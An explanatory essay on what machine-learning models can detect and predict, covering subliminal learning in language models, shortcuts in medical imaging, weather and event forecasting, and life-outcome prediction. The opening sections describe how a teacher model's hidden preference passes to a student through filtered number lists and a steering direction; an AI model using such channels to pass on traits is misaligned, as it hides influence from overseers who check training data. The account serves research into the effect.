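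The second weight moves the wrong way, but the step as a whole points towards the teacher. Multiplying each weight's change in this step by the teacher's change to the same weight, then adding the products, gives 1.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. For small changes this sum is always the square of the change in output, here 0.5², so it cannot be negative for any input. If the student starts from different weights, the gap between the two outputs mostly reflects the different starting points, and the sum can be negative. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that even when the student and teacher start from the same weights, the theory covers only the first step.

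In language models, the student usually receives only the numbers that the teacher produced, not the probabilities behind them. Each number is a noisy sample, so experiments typically use about 10,000 lists. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) found that a few hundred examples were enough to recover the teacher's direction when the student received the full probabilities.

The student may learn something fairly simple. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity of the teacher's layers with and without the instruction to love an animal, and averaged the difference to get a single direction. When they added this direction to the original model's activity while it wrote numbers, the resulting data passed on the preference without the instruction. Removing the direction from an instructed teacher eliminated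 nearly all of the effect. Training shifted the student's own activity in a similar direction, and undoing that shift removed over half of its new preference.

The same direction affects both the model's statements about animals and which numbers it tends to produce. Even after filtering removes mentions of animals, a student predicts the remaining numbers better if it shifts in that direction. A different model may not have this connection. Blank and colleagues found that directions taken from OLMo, another public model, made it worse at predicting numbers from a biased Qwen teacher.

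### A disputed effect

Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside these experiments. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect in public models to the use of LoRA to train the student. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to each table of weights. The correction is the product of two narrow tables, whose width is the rank. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table, a rank of 8 means adjusting 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

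With Qwen and a teacher model that favored cats, 9.5% of answers named cats before training. After training, the share was 10.7% at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8 and 1.4% at rank 128. For eagles, the effect was strongest at ranks of 64 or more. When Nief and colleagues adjusted all the weights, which is called full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared.

The effect also depended on which model the prompt named. During training, Qwen's default instruction identified the student as Qwen. When the researchers replaced this with an instruction naming ChatGPT, the rank-8 student named cats in only 1% of answers. Switching on the correction only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect. The researchers conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably.

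Blank and colleagues also saw no effect under full fine-tuning. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a small public model, so LoRA is not necessary for it. Nief and colleagues used the same step size and number of examples at every rank, which may have suited some ranks better than others. Their evidence shows that the effect is sensitive to training choices, which is a weaker claim than the one in their paper's title.

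Researchers also disagree about whether the teacher and student must share starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must, because only a model with the same internal structure can recover the preference from the numbers. Tang and colleagues found transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size and even architecture, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students were more likely to choose the teacher's animal than any comparison student was, and the typical gain among them was 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% were, and the typical gain was under one point.

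Part of the signal in these small models was also simple number frequency. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then filled new lists with numbers drawn at random with those frequencies. The artificial lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In earlier experiments with larger models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. People can count the numbers too, but they lack the link between those frequencies and a favourite animal, which exists only in the models' weights.

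### Fitting noise

A method that can use faint patterns can also fit accidental ones, which is known as overfitting. If there are again 400 cues, but no real gap between patients and healthy people on any of them, the measured gaps in a sample of 100 people per group will still typically be around 0.14 standard deviations in one direction or the other. A formula that uses these gaps as weights will have an AUC of about 0.98 in that sample, because the sign of every weight matches the direction of the gap measured there, but an AUC of 0.5 on new people.

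The formula built from 400 real cues of strength 0.1 has an AUC of about 0.99 on the same number of training cases, so the useful formula and the worthless one have nearly the same training score. On new people, the useful formula scores 0.79 and the worthless one 0.5. Looking for interactions increases the risk of finding false patterns, because there are so many pairs of variables. A hundred variables form 4,950 pairs, and if none of the pairs has a real effect, about 225 will still have estimated effects more than two standard errors from zero by chance.

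Testing on held-out data guards against overfitting because accidental patterns in the training sample would recur there only by chance. Overfitting therefore cannot explain the result of Ilyas and colleagues, whose network was tested on photographs that were not in its training data.

Held-out cases protect less well against chance patterns if people keep using the same ones to choose between models. Suppose a team tests 100 worthless models on 100 patients and 100 healthy people. The best model will have an AUC of about 0.60 by luck, so reporting that score would be misleading. Careful teams therefore choose a model on one held-out set and test it once on another. Even then, a model that relies on a shortcut can pass the test if the shortcut is also present in the held-out cases. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label for reasons unrelated to the thing being predicted.

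## Medical images: signals experts cannot see, and signals that are artefacts

Hospitals differ in their patients, machines and habits, so a collection of medical images can contain many shortcuts. Suppose a team collects 1,000 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals to train a network to detect pneumonia. The first hospital treats severe cases, and 400 of its X-rays show pneumonia. The second mostly screens healthy people, and only 50 of its X-rays do. Staff at the first hospital also place a small metal marker in the corner of every picture. A network that learned only to give marked pictures a high score and all others a low one would have an AUC of 0.75, counting ties as half a correct ranking. (The figures are invented.)

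Held-out X-rays from the same two hospitals would again give an AUC of 0.75, because they contain the marker too. The team would see the failure only by scoring each hospital separately or by testing the network at a third one, where the AUC would fall to 0.5.

If a network detects something in a scan that doctors can't see, it may have found a real difference between bodies, or only a trace of how the patients were chosen and the images were taken. Several research groups have tried to work out which of these explains why networks can identify sex from retinal photographs and race from X-rays.

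### Sex from retinal photographs

The retinal network of Korot and colleagues followed an earlier one from Google. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs from 284,335 people. Some were volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and the others were patients of EyePACS, an American service that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. They tested the networks on 12,026 other people from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS, and the AUC for predicting sex was 0.97 in both groups.

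A shortcut like the metal marker is unlikely here. The AUC was equally high within each group, so recognising which collection a photograph came from would not have helped. UK Biobank photographed everyone with the same model of camera.

To find out what the networks used, Poplin and colleagues made heat maps, which colour the parts of a picture that influence the output. Eye doctors examined the maps for 100 photographs without knowing which prediction each map was for. The maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but they don't show what differs there between men and women. The maps also came from smaller, less accurate networks that the researchers trained separately, so the main network may have used something else.

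Eye doctors' guesses ranged from the thickness of the optic nerve to traces of mascara. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, objected that nobody had replicated the result and that Google had not shared its network. They trained their own network on UK Biobank photographs. It classified 82.9% correctly, and they used it to test some of the guesses.

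One guess was that the network identified women from a patchy pattern in the retina. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off at random, which might produce such a pattern. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so their retinas cannot have this pattern. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs of their retinas as female, so it did not depend on the pattern.

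Dieck and colleagues also covered parts of 120 photographs with grey squares and recorded how the network's output changed. Covering the area around the optic disc strongly affected the output in 80% of them, and covering the fovea, the centre of sharpest vision, did so in about half. But the researchers also marked the disc and fovea in 15,000 photographs and found that their sizes, positions and distance apart hardly differed between the sexes. They then looked through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with a high score, and noticed that the angles between blood vessels near the disc tended to differ between the sexes.

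People could make little use of this cue. The researchers made an online quiz that explained the vessel angles, gave 50 practice photographs with feedback and then tested people on 50 more. The 210 people who finished it averaged 54% correct, and ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else. The best scored around 70%.

Takehiro Yamashita's group instead used quantities that people can name, and reached an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. The group's later model used 42 measurements and 1,653 eyes of people aged 40 or over on the Japanese island of Kumejima. The group reports its result as 80.4% accuracy, but this is probably an AUC of 0.80, because the method section gives AUC as the measure, and the average scores reported for men and women imply an AUC of about 0.81 and only about 74% correct answers.

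An AUC of 0.80 means that the average scores of men and women are about 1.2 standard deviations apart, while 0.97 means about 2.7. The measurements therefore give a little under half the separation that the Google network achieved. The comparison is rough because the populations differ and the Japanese models were trained on far fewer photographs. In *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024) wrote that identifying the important factors had "proved impossible", and the group still called them elusive in its 2026 study.

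The 2024 study also shows how two measurements can be correlated because both differ between the sexes. The researchers gave each retina a score from 0 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). Across all participants, this score had a correlation of −0.40 with height, because men are taller and have lower scores. The correlation was only 0.01 among men and −0.04 among women, so neither measurement helps to predict the other among people of the same sex. Eyeball length still had a correlation of about −0.12 with the score within each sex, so it may contribute a little to the score.

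Other groups have repeated the basic result. *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* reports an AUC of 0.94 for a network tested on Malay, Chinese and Indian patients, and *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* cites another network that reached 0.80. When Korot and colleagues tested their network at Moorfields Eye Hospital, its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. Accuracy there was 85.4% for patients with a healthy fovea and 69.4% for those with foveal disease. The fovea may hold some of the cues, or the disease may make photographs too unlike the training data.

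A result that holds in so many populations is unlikely to be an artefact. The difference between men's and women's retinas is almost certainly real, even though nobody can name most of the cues.

### Race from X-rays and CT scans

Race is a harder case, because it is a social category and radiologists know of no sign of it in an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict whether patients had reported their race as Asian, Black or White. They used three collections of chest X-rays, from Boston, Stanford and Atlanta, with about 209,000 patients. The AUC for each group was 0.97 to 0.99 on held-out patients from the collection a network was trained on, and 0.91 to 0.98 on the other two collections. For chest CT scans, a network that distinguished Black from White patients reached an AUC of 0.96, and 0.87 and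 0.90 on two outside collections.

The researchers then checked how well known differences between the groups could predict race without a picture.

| Information available to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses, in two collections | 0.57 and 0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.97 to 0.99 |

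The networks also recognised race about equally well in men and women, in different age groups and in patients whose X-rays showed no disease. Within groups of similar body-mass index, the AUC was still 0.92 to 0.99. It stayed at about 0.95 when the researchers cut off the brightest values in the image, where bone shows up.

They also trained networks on filtered pictures. A low-pass filter keeps broad areas of light and dark and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks still did well when low-pass filtering had heavily blurred the pictures. After strong high-pass filtering, the radiologists on the team could not tell that they were looking at an X-ray, but networks trained on these pictures kept a high AUC. When an X-ray was split into nine equal parts, most parts alone were nearly as informative as the whole picture. Networks did better than chance even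 on pictures reduced to 4 by 4 pixels.

Gichoya and colleagues state in their summary that the networks do not rely on proxies for race, but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that the proxies they had on record can't explain the result. By the formula for combining independent weak cues, about 220 cues as weak as body-mass index would be enough for an AUC of 0.97, and a chest X-ray shows many features that hospitals don't record. The researchers accept that a combination of features could be partly responsible. One of their results also suggests that disease plays some part, because a network trained on data with equal disease distribution had an AUC of only 0.75. But balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so some of the drop may come from having less training data.

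The way staff take the X-rays is another possible source. Networks trained on X-rays from a single machine or a single hospital site did about as well as the others, so Black and White patients going to different machines can't fully explain the result. But staff can change the exposure and the patient's position on the same machine, and Gichoya and colleagues say only that procedures in two of the collections were "presumably" independent of race. A difference in exposure would affect the whole image, which would fit the finding that no one region is essential.

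### Shortcuts in heart scans

Studies of the heart have found clearer evidence of shortcuts. *Deep Learning Discovery of Demographic Biomarkers in Echocardiography* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) trained networks on 99,909 heart ultrasound videos from Stanford. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93 on held-out videos and 0.85 at a second hospital, Cedars-Sinai. They predicted race much less well, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai.

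To test whether a network could use sex as a shortcut to predicting race, the researchers built several training sets of the same size from the Cedars-Sinai videos. When half of the White patients and half of the others were men, the AUC for telling White patients from the rest was 0.57. As the researchers raised the share of men among White patients and the share of women among the others, the AUC rose to 0.84, the same as for predicting sex. When they trained networks to predict sex and varied the racial mix, the AUC stayed between 0.81 and 0.83.

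Such a rise is possible only if the test videos have the same imbalance, because knowing a patient's sex doesn't help guess race in a balanced set. As with the metal marker, an ordinary held-out test won't reveal the problem.

Duffy and colleagues also predicted race from patients' diagnoses, age and sex alone and got an AUC of 0.62, about as good as their video network. Known differences between patients are therefore enough to explain the heart ultrasound result. The question remains open for chest X-rays, where a similar model reached 0.65 and the networks reached at least 0.97.

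Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, looked for the part of a heart scan that reveals a person's race. They used magnetic resonance images of 218 Black and 218 White people from UK Biobank, matched by age and sex and all scanned in the same town on the same type of scanner. A network told the two groups apart with 95.9% accuracy. When they cropped the images tightly around the heart and trained the network again, accuracy fell to 55.4%, close to chance. When they blurred only the heart, accuracy was 91.3%.

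The network relied mainly on cues outside the heart. Heat maps mostly highlighted either other parts of the body, such as the fat under the skin, or scanning artefacts, such as faint repeated echoes of skin and fat. Only 6% of the maps highlighted the heart most strongly.

The heart region probably contains such cues too, though. A network given only outlines of the heart chambers and muscle that experts had traced by hand was right 74.2% of the time, more often than the network given the cropped images. The outlines may have kept the heart's position in the frame, which depends on the surrounding body and is lost in cropping.

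Lee and colleagues also repeated the test with people matched for body-mass index as well as age, and report that accuracy fell to 55.4%. If that is right, differences in body fat explain nearly all of the network's success. But they report the same figure for cropped images, so it could be a copying error. The result also fits poorly with the chest X-rays, where race remained easy to predict among people of similar body-mass index.

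### Whether a disease detector uses race

Hospitals use networks to find disease, and a disease detector might treat patients differently by race without anyone noticing. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the X-ray study, investigated this risk using a network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays. The researchers replaced the network's last layer with a new one trained to predict race and kept all the other weights fixed. The modified network reached an AUC of 0.86, which they took as a sign that the disease detector had learned to recognise race.

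Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* that this test can't show that the detector uses the information. Suppose the layer before the last one produces two numbers, the first depending on fluid around the lungs and the second on race. The detector might calculate its disease output by multiplying the first by 1 and the second by 0, so that race has no influence on the output. A new last layer could still predict race perfectly by giving all the weight to the second number. A high score in the test therefore leaves open whether the detector uses race, although a low score would rule it out.

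Comparing error rates between racial groups is more direct, but the groups in a test set often differ in other ways. In the Boston collection, 27% of scans from White patients showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 16% of those from Black patients, who were also younger on average. Glocker and colleagues redrew the test sets so that the groups had similar ages and rates of disease. This removed some, but not all, of the differences in error rates.

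### What a second hospital can show

The lymph-node network of Pizzochero and Ratti had an AUC of 0.98 in the hospital that supplied its training slides and 0.94 in another. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that "predicted" is mostly the wrong word for what the network did with the second hospital's results. Philosophers say that a theory accommodates a fact if someone built the theory to fit it, and predicts the fact if not. General relativity impressed people by predicting that the Sun bends starlight, and the agreement would have counted for less if Einstein had adjusted the theory to produce that result.

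By this definition, a correct answer on any new picture looks like a prediction, because nobody fitted the network to that picture. Pizzochero and Ratti reply that training fits a network to patterns, and individual pictures matter only because they contain those patterns. A held-out slide from the training hospital has the same kinds of cancer and staining patterns as the training slides, so a correct answer on it is an accommodation. A slide from the second hospital shares the cancer patterns but has different staining, so a correct answer is partly a prediction. If a slide shared no patterns with the training data, a correct answer would be luck.

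To estimate where an answer falls between pure accommodation (0) and pure prediction (1), they use the patch's distance from its ten nearest training patches in the network's internal coding. Nine in ten correct answers at the second hospital scored below 0.21, and the highest score was 0.36. The median was almost the same as for correct answers on held-out slides from the training hospital. The network's confidence tended to fall as a patch's distance from the training data increased, even when the answer was right.

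Pizzochero and Ratti found something similar in ESM-2, a much larger model from Meta that fills in missing parts of protein sequences. They tested it on 300 proteins that were added to a public database about five years after the model's training data ended. Its correct answers had a median score of 0.17. They conclude that most correct outputs of machine-learning models are closer to accommodation than to prediction.

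This measure may favour their conclusion, because the internal coding leaves out whatever the network has learned to ignore. A network that ignores staining will place slides from the two hospitals close together, however different they look to a person. A low score can therefore mean either that a picture resembled the training data or that the network performed well on a picture that did not. Their definition also makes it impossible for a network to make pure predictions reliably.

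Their practical advice doesn't depend on the label. A correct answer is stronger evidence when irrelevant patterns have changed between training and testing. But the result at the second hospital can't establish that the network's cues are signs of cancer, because the network could be using an artefact present at both hospitals. Duffy and colleagues note a similar risk in their own study, where both hospitals mainly used the same model of ultrasound machine. The networks that identify patients' race also passed tests at other hospitals, and researchers still don't know what cues they use.

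### How to test for a shortcut

No single test rules out every shortcut, so a careful team will combine several.

- Test the network at outside sites that differ in whatever might be the shortcut, such as equipment or the mix of patients. Report the score for each site separately, because pooling them lets a network gain from recognising the hospital.
- Try a placebo outcome, meaning something the picture cannot plausibly show. For example, a team could train the same kind of network to predict patients' diets from X-rays of their knees. If it beats chance, it must be using indirect cues such as age, sex or hospital, and the same cues may be inflating the main result. The Kumejima data show how large this effect can be. Far more men than women there smoked, and the retinal sex score alone would separate smokers from non-smokers with an AUC of roughly 0.69, although it hardly differed between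 smokers and non-smokers of the same sex.
- Mask the part of the picture that should matter, then train and test again. A score that barely falls, as when Lee and colleagues blurred the heart, means that there are enough cues elsewhere. Then do the reverse and keep only that part. Retraining matters because a grey patch can confuse a network that has never seen one.
- Stratify by possible confounders, which are variables related to both the picture and the outcome. Calculate the score separately for men and women, for each age group and for each scanner, or match the groups before training. This works only for variables that somebody recorded.
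- Look for cases in which the suspected cue and the label come apart, as they do in Turner syndrome. Even a few dozen such cases can rule out an explanation that thousands of ordinary ones cannot.

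## Predicting events and human behaviour: gains and limits

A network can make large errors even when it relies on no shortcuts, because its inputs may hold too little information about the outcome. Today's pressure, wind and temperature largely determine tomorrow's weather, but a nine-year-old's family circumstances are a much weaker guide to the child's school grades at fifteen.

### Where prediction errors come from

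Statisticians divide a model's expected squared error into three parts. Suppose a model predicts pupils' grade averages on a scale from 1 to 4. It has to give the same prediction to all pupils whose recorded information is identical. In one such group, the pupils' real averages have a mean of 3.0 and a variance of 0.36. If researchers trained the model many times on fresh samples, its predictions for this group would average 2.8 and have a variance of 0.09. The expected squared error for a new pupil in the group is then (3.0 − 2.8)² + 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.49, so a typical error is 0.7 grade points.

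The 0.04 from the first term is squared bias, which arises when a model can't match the real relationship, as when it fits a straight line to a curve. The 0.09 is variance, which comes from chance differences in which cases end up in the training sample. The 0.36 is irreducible error, which would remain even if the model predicted the group's true mean exactly.

More training cases reduce variance. A larger or more flexible model can reduce bias, although it may increase variance when cases are few. At best, these two remedies would lower the squared error here from 0.49 to 0.36, and the typical error from 0.7 to 0.6. Reducing the error further requires better inputs or an outcome that is easier to predict. But *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) points out that each new input splits people into smaller groups,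 which leaves fewer cases for estimating each group's mean.

The term "irreducible error" can mislead, because this error depends on what researchers have measured. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, distinguish error caused by missing knowledge from error caused by real randomness. They argue that nobody can tell how much error is random until all the error from missing knowledge has been removed.

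A poor test score may also reflect too little training data. Researchers often report R², the share of an outcome's variation that a model accounts for. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 is no better than a simple baseline such as always predicting the average, and negative scores are worse than the baseline. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, derive a number *L* that measures how much a model with many inputs will fit noise. For a broad class of models and large samples, the best possible model would score at least (R² + *L*)/(1 + *L*), where R² is the actual model's score. If a model scores 0 and *L* is 0.25, at least 20% of the variation is predictable in principle.

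Their models of American stock returns had negative scores, yet the formula estimated true predictability at 20% or more. The 20% estimate remains unconfirmed, because the best existing models reach only 1–2% for monthly returns. The formula did better for movements in the Treasury bill rate that the rate's previous value doesn't explain. It gave a minimum of 10%, which a more flexible model then reached.

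### Weather

A physics-based weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and uses equations for air movement, heat and moisture to calculate what comes next. A learned model usually starts from the same estimate but replaces the equations with a network trained on decades of past weather. The network predicts the state of the atmosphere some hours later, then uses that prediction as the input for the next step. It produces a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, while a physics-based forecast runs on a supercomputer.

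The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose physics model is the usual benchmark, began running its own machine-learning model, AIFS, operationally in February 2025. It reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on some measures. In July 2025 it added a version that produces many forecasts at once.

Several studies nevertheless found that learned models were worse at predicting extremes. This is partly because of how the models were trained. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 30°C or 40°C. A network trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, 35°C, and its squared error will always be 25. A single run of a physics model will predict either 30°C or 40°C. If its prediction is independent of the actual temperature, its squared error will average 50. But it will correctly predict half of the 40°C days, while the network will predict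 none of them.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that this difference explains why an earlier 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues found physics-based models better at forecasting record heat. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues instead compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts meant to cover the range of possible outcomes. They tested two learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on land temperatures in 2022. A record was any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour.

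Their main measure, the continuous ranked probability score, is the average distance between an ensemble's members and the actual temperature, minus half the average distance between members. A low score requires forecasts that are close to the actual temperature and whose spread reflects their real uncertainty. They scored forecasts of whether a record would occur with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the record occurred, 0 if it did not).

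| Ensemble | Better than raw physics, all temperatures | Better than raw physics, occurrence of records | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| Physics with statistical correction | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| Raw physics | – | – | 39–45% |

The first two columns of figures are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last covers all the lead times tested. The raw physics ensemble was too narrow, and records happened 1.48 times as often as it forecast. A standard statistical correction fixed most of the complete misses but forecast records too often. WeatherNext 2 forecast records at close to the right frequency, with a ratio of 0.97. The advantage of both learned models over the raw physics ensemble shrank from about 30% at 12 hours to 14–18% at five days.

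These results are strong evidence about heat, but they cover a single year. A temperature that sets a local record may also appear in the network's training data, from another month or a nearby place. A harder test came in 2025, when Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed every tropical cyclone of categories 3 to 5 from the training data of a learned model, FourCastNet. The retrained model underestimated category 5 storms. But when they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could forecast some of them there, apparently by using what it had learned from other basins. FourCastNet is older than the ensembles in the heat study and gives a single forecast, so newer models may do better.

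### Choices in psychology experiments

In many psychology experiments, people make a long series of simple choices. For *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) collected records from 160 such experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and over ten million choices, and wrote them out as text. They trained a public language model, Meta's Llama, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had seen and done so far. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

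In nearly every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of participants it had not been trained on better than specialised psychological models did. It also did well on unfamiliar tasks, including one that changed the story around a known task, one that offered three options where the training versions had two, and one that tested logical reasoning, which the training experiments did not cover.

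The task with the changed story shows what such predictions involve. In a common version, a player chooses between two spaceships. Each usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other one, and the player looks for treasure there. Suppose a spaceship goes to the planet it rarely visits and the player finds treasure. A player who repeats any choice that led to treasure will take the same spaceship again, while one who thinks about the routes will switch, because the other spaceship is more likely to fly to that planet.

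Some people mostly follow one of these strategies, and others mix them. Centaur reproduces this spread, as *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes. Its average loss on human choices in the task is 0.51, which corresponds to assigning a probability of about 60% to the option the person chose, compared with 50% for guessing.

But Centaur has no explicit mechanism for working out where a spaceship is likely to go. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) therefore calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that the same method could fit any data with statistical regularities, including data that no human produced. If a player has chosen the same spaceship ten times in a row, a model can predict the eleventh choice without accounting for the player's reasons. An explanation should also indicate how the player would respond if something changed, such as the routes.

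Nai Ding's group at Zhejiang University tested whether Centaur depends on the instructions by replacing the description of a task with an order always to choose one particular letter. A person who understood the order would obey it, but Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices well on several tasks. It must have relied largely on regularities in the sequence of choices. The test is less decisive about whether Centaur can understand instructions, because the text still included the participants' earlier choices. Those choices plainly did not follow the order, so a good predictor would predict that later ones wouldn't either.

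Centaur can still be useful to psychologists without explaining anything. If it predicts choices better than the best theory of a task, the theory has missed some regularity.

### World events

Training sets are harder to build for forecasting elections, company results or oil prices, because each question is partly new. Most AI forecasters are therefore built around general language models. Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it. Several models then make forecasts, and another examines their reasoning to produce a final probability.

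The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared such systems with its professional forecasters since 2024. It combines the forecasts of ten leading bots into one team forecast and those of the professionals into another. The score depends on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to the actual outcome, and a negative score means the bots did worse. On yes-or-no questions, the bot team would score −20 if it always gave the actual outcome a probability of 57% when the professionals gave it 70%.

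| Tournament | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the latest result, reports a difference between the teams that is far too small to distinguish from chance, but this doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. In spring, when the teams shared 99 questions, the plausible range ran from about 5 points behind to 2 points ahead. Four of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring. Combining more bots did not help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.1. Averaging cancels unrelated errors, but adding many weak forecasters can reduce accuracy by more than averaging improves it.

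An AI also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about four months.

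Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, are a more demanding standard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from them on the institute's own benchmark. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for differences in the questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving systems are being compared with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the institute lists the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

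Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters see the market price. Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August had done worse than that price, and none had clearly beaten it after allowing for the number of comparisons. Because a program that copied the price would have outscored most of them, good scores on these questions are weak evidence that a system has found anything the market missed.

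AI forecasters' advantage may come mostly from how much evidence they can process. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, reports that the company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. People with limited time often have to rely on judgement instead of such research.

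It is less clear how well these systems handle questions that would help someone choose a policy, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Forecasts several years ahead are also largely untested, because competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough.

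### Life outcomes

Predictions about individual lives have improved much less. The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, used a study that had followed American children since their birth around 2000. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables collected up to age nine, along with some children's outcomes at age fifteen. 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for other children, including grades, eviction and the family's material hardship.

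The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.19, the best result for grades, the typical error is only 10% smaller than the error from predicting the average for everyone. A simple formula did nearly as well with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and a measure of the outcome, or something close to it, at age nine.

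To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far from the best model's prediction. The main interviewer did not know a child's predicted or actual grades.

Some causes of the prediction errors arose after the data collection ended. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 for Charles (a pseudonym, like the other names), but he reported 1.75 for a term in which he attended online school from the basement and often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs. Other causes were already present but unmeasured. Lola, who did better than predicted, had a neighbour, grandparents and an aunt who helped her and her mother. Some errors also came from coarse measurement. Hennessey had told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest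 answer available, so it could not distinguish a distant relationship from one with physical fights and threats.

These interviews can't show how much each cause contributed, since people can usually find a plausible reason for an unexpected result afterwards. But they make it doubtful that a few extra survey questions would have helped much, because the researchers found no small set of missing variables that mattered across families.

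The training set was also small, with only 2,121 children. Even if every variable had just two values, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, so no model could estimate the average outcome for each. By Chen and colleagues' argument, the low score could understate how predictable grades are. A recent Dutch competition, *PreFer* (Predicting Fertility), tested this explanation with far more data. PreFer's *The task, goal, and research questions* sets the task of predicting which people aged 18 to 45 in 2020 would have a child in the next three years.

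Sivak and Stulp (2026), in *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?*, report that more than 150 people submitted over 70 models, which predicted births with only modest accuracy. Participants could use official registers covering the whole Dutch population or a survey with richer information, such as whether people intended to have children. The survey models did slightly better than the register models, and combining the two kinds improved accuracy only slightly more. Sivak and Stulp conclude that small samples are unlikely to be the main reason for the modest accuracy.

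They suggest that life outcomes may be inherently unpredictable, but even the best models fell short of the limit set by chance in conception and pregnancy, so some of the remaining error could come from things that neither dataset recorded. Predictability also depends on the outcome. Yan and Rahal note that whether somebody will have a child is easier to predict than when, and that a person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than their vote three elections later.

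### Predicting groups and individuals

A model can predict a group's total accurately without being able to predict which members will contribute to it. A model is well calibrated if events happen as often as it forecasts. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives each of 1,000 people a 20% chance of having a child, and their outcomes are independent. About 200 of them will have a child, and the total will typically differ from 200 by only about 13. This is precise enough for planning maternity care, but it doesn't show which people will have a child.

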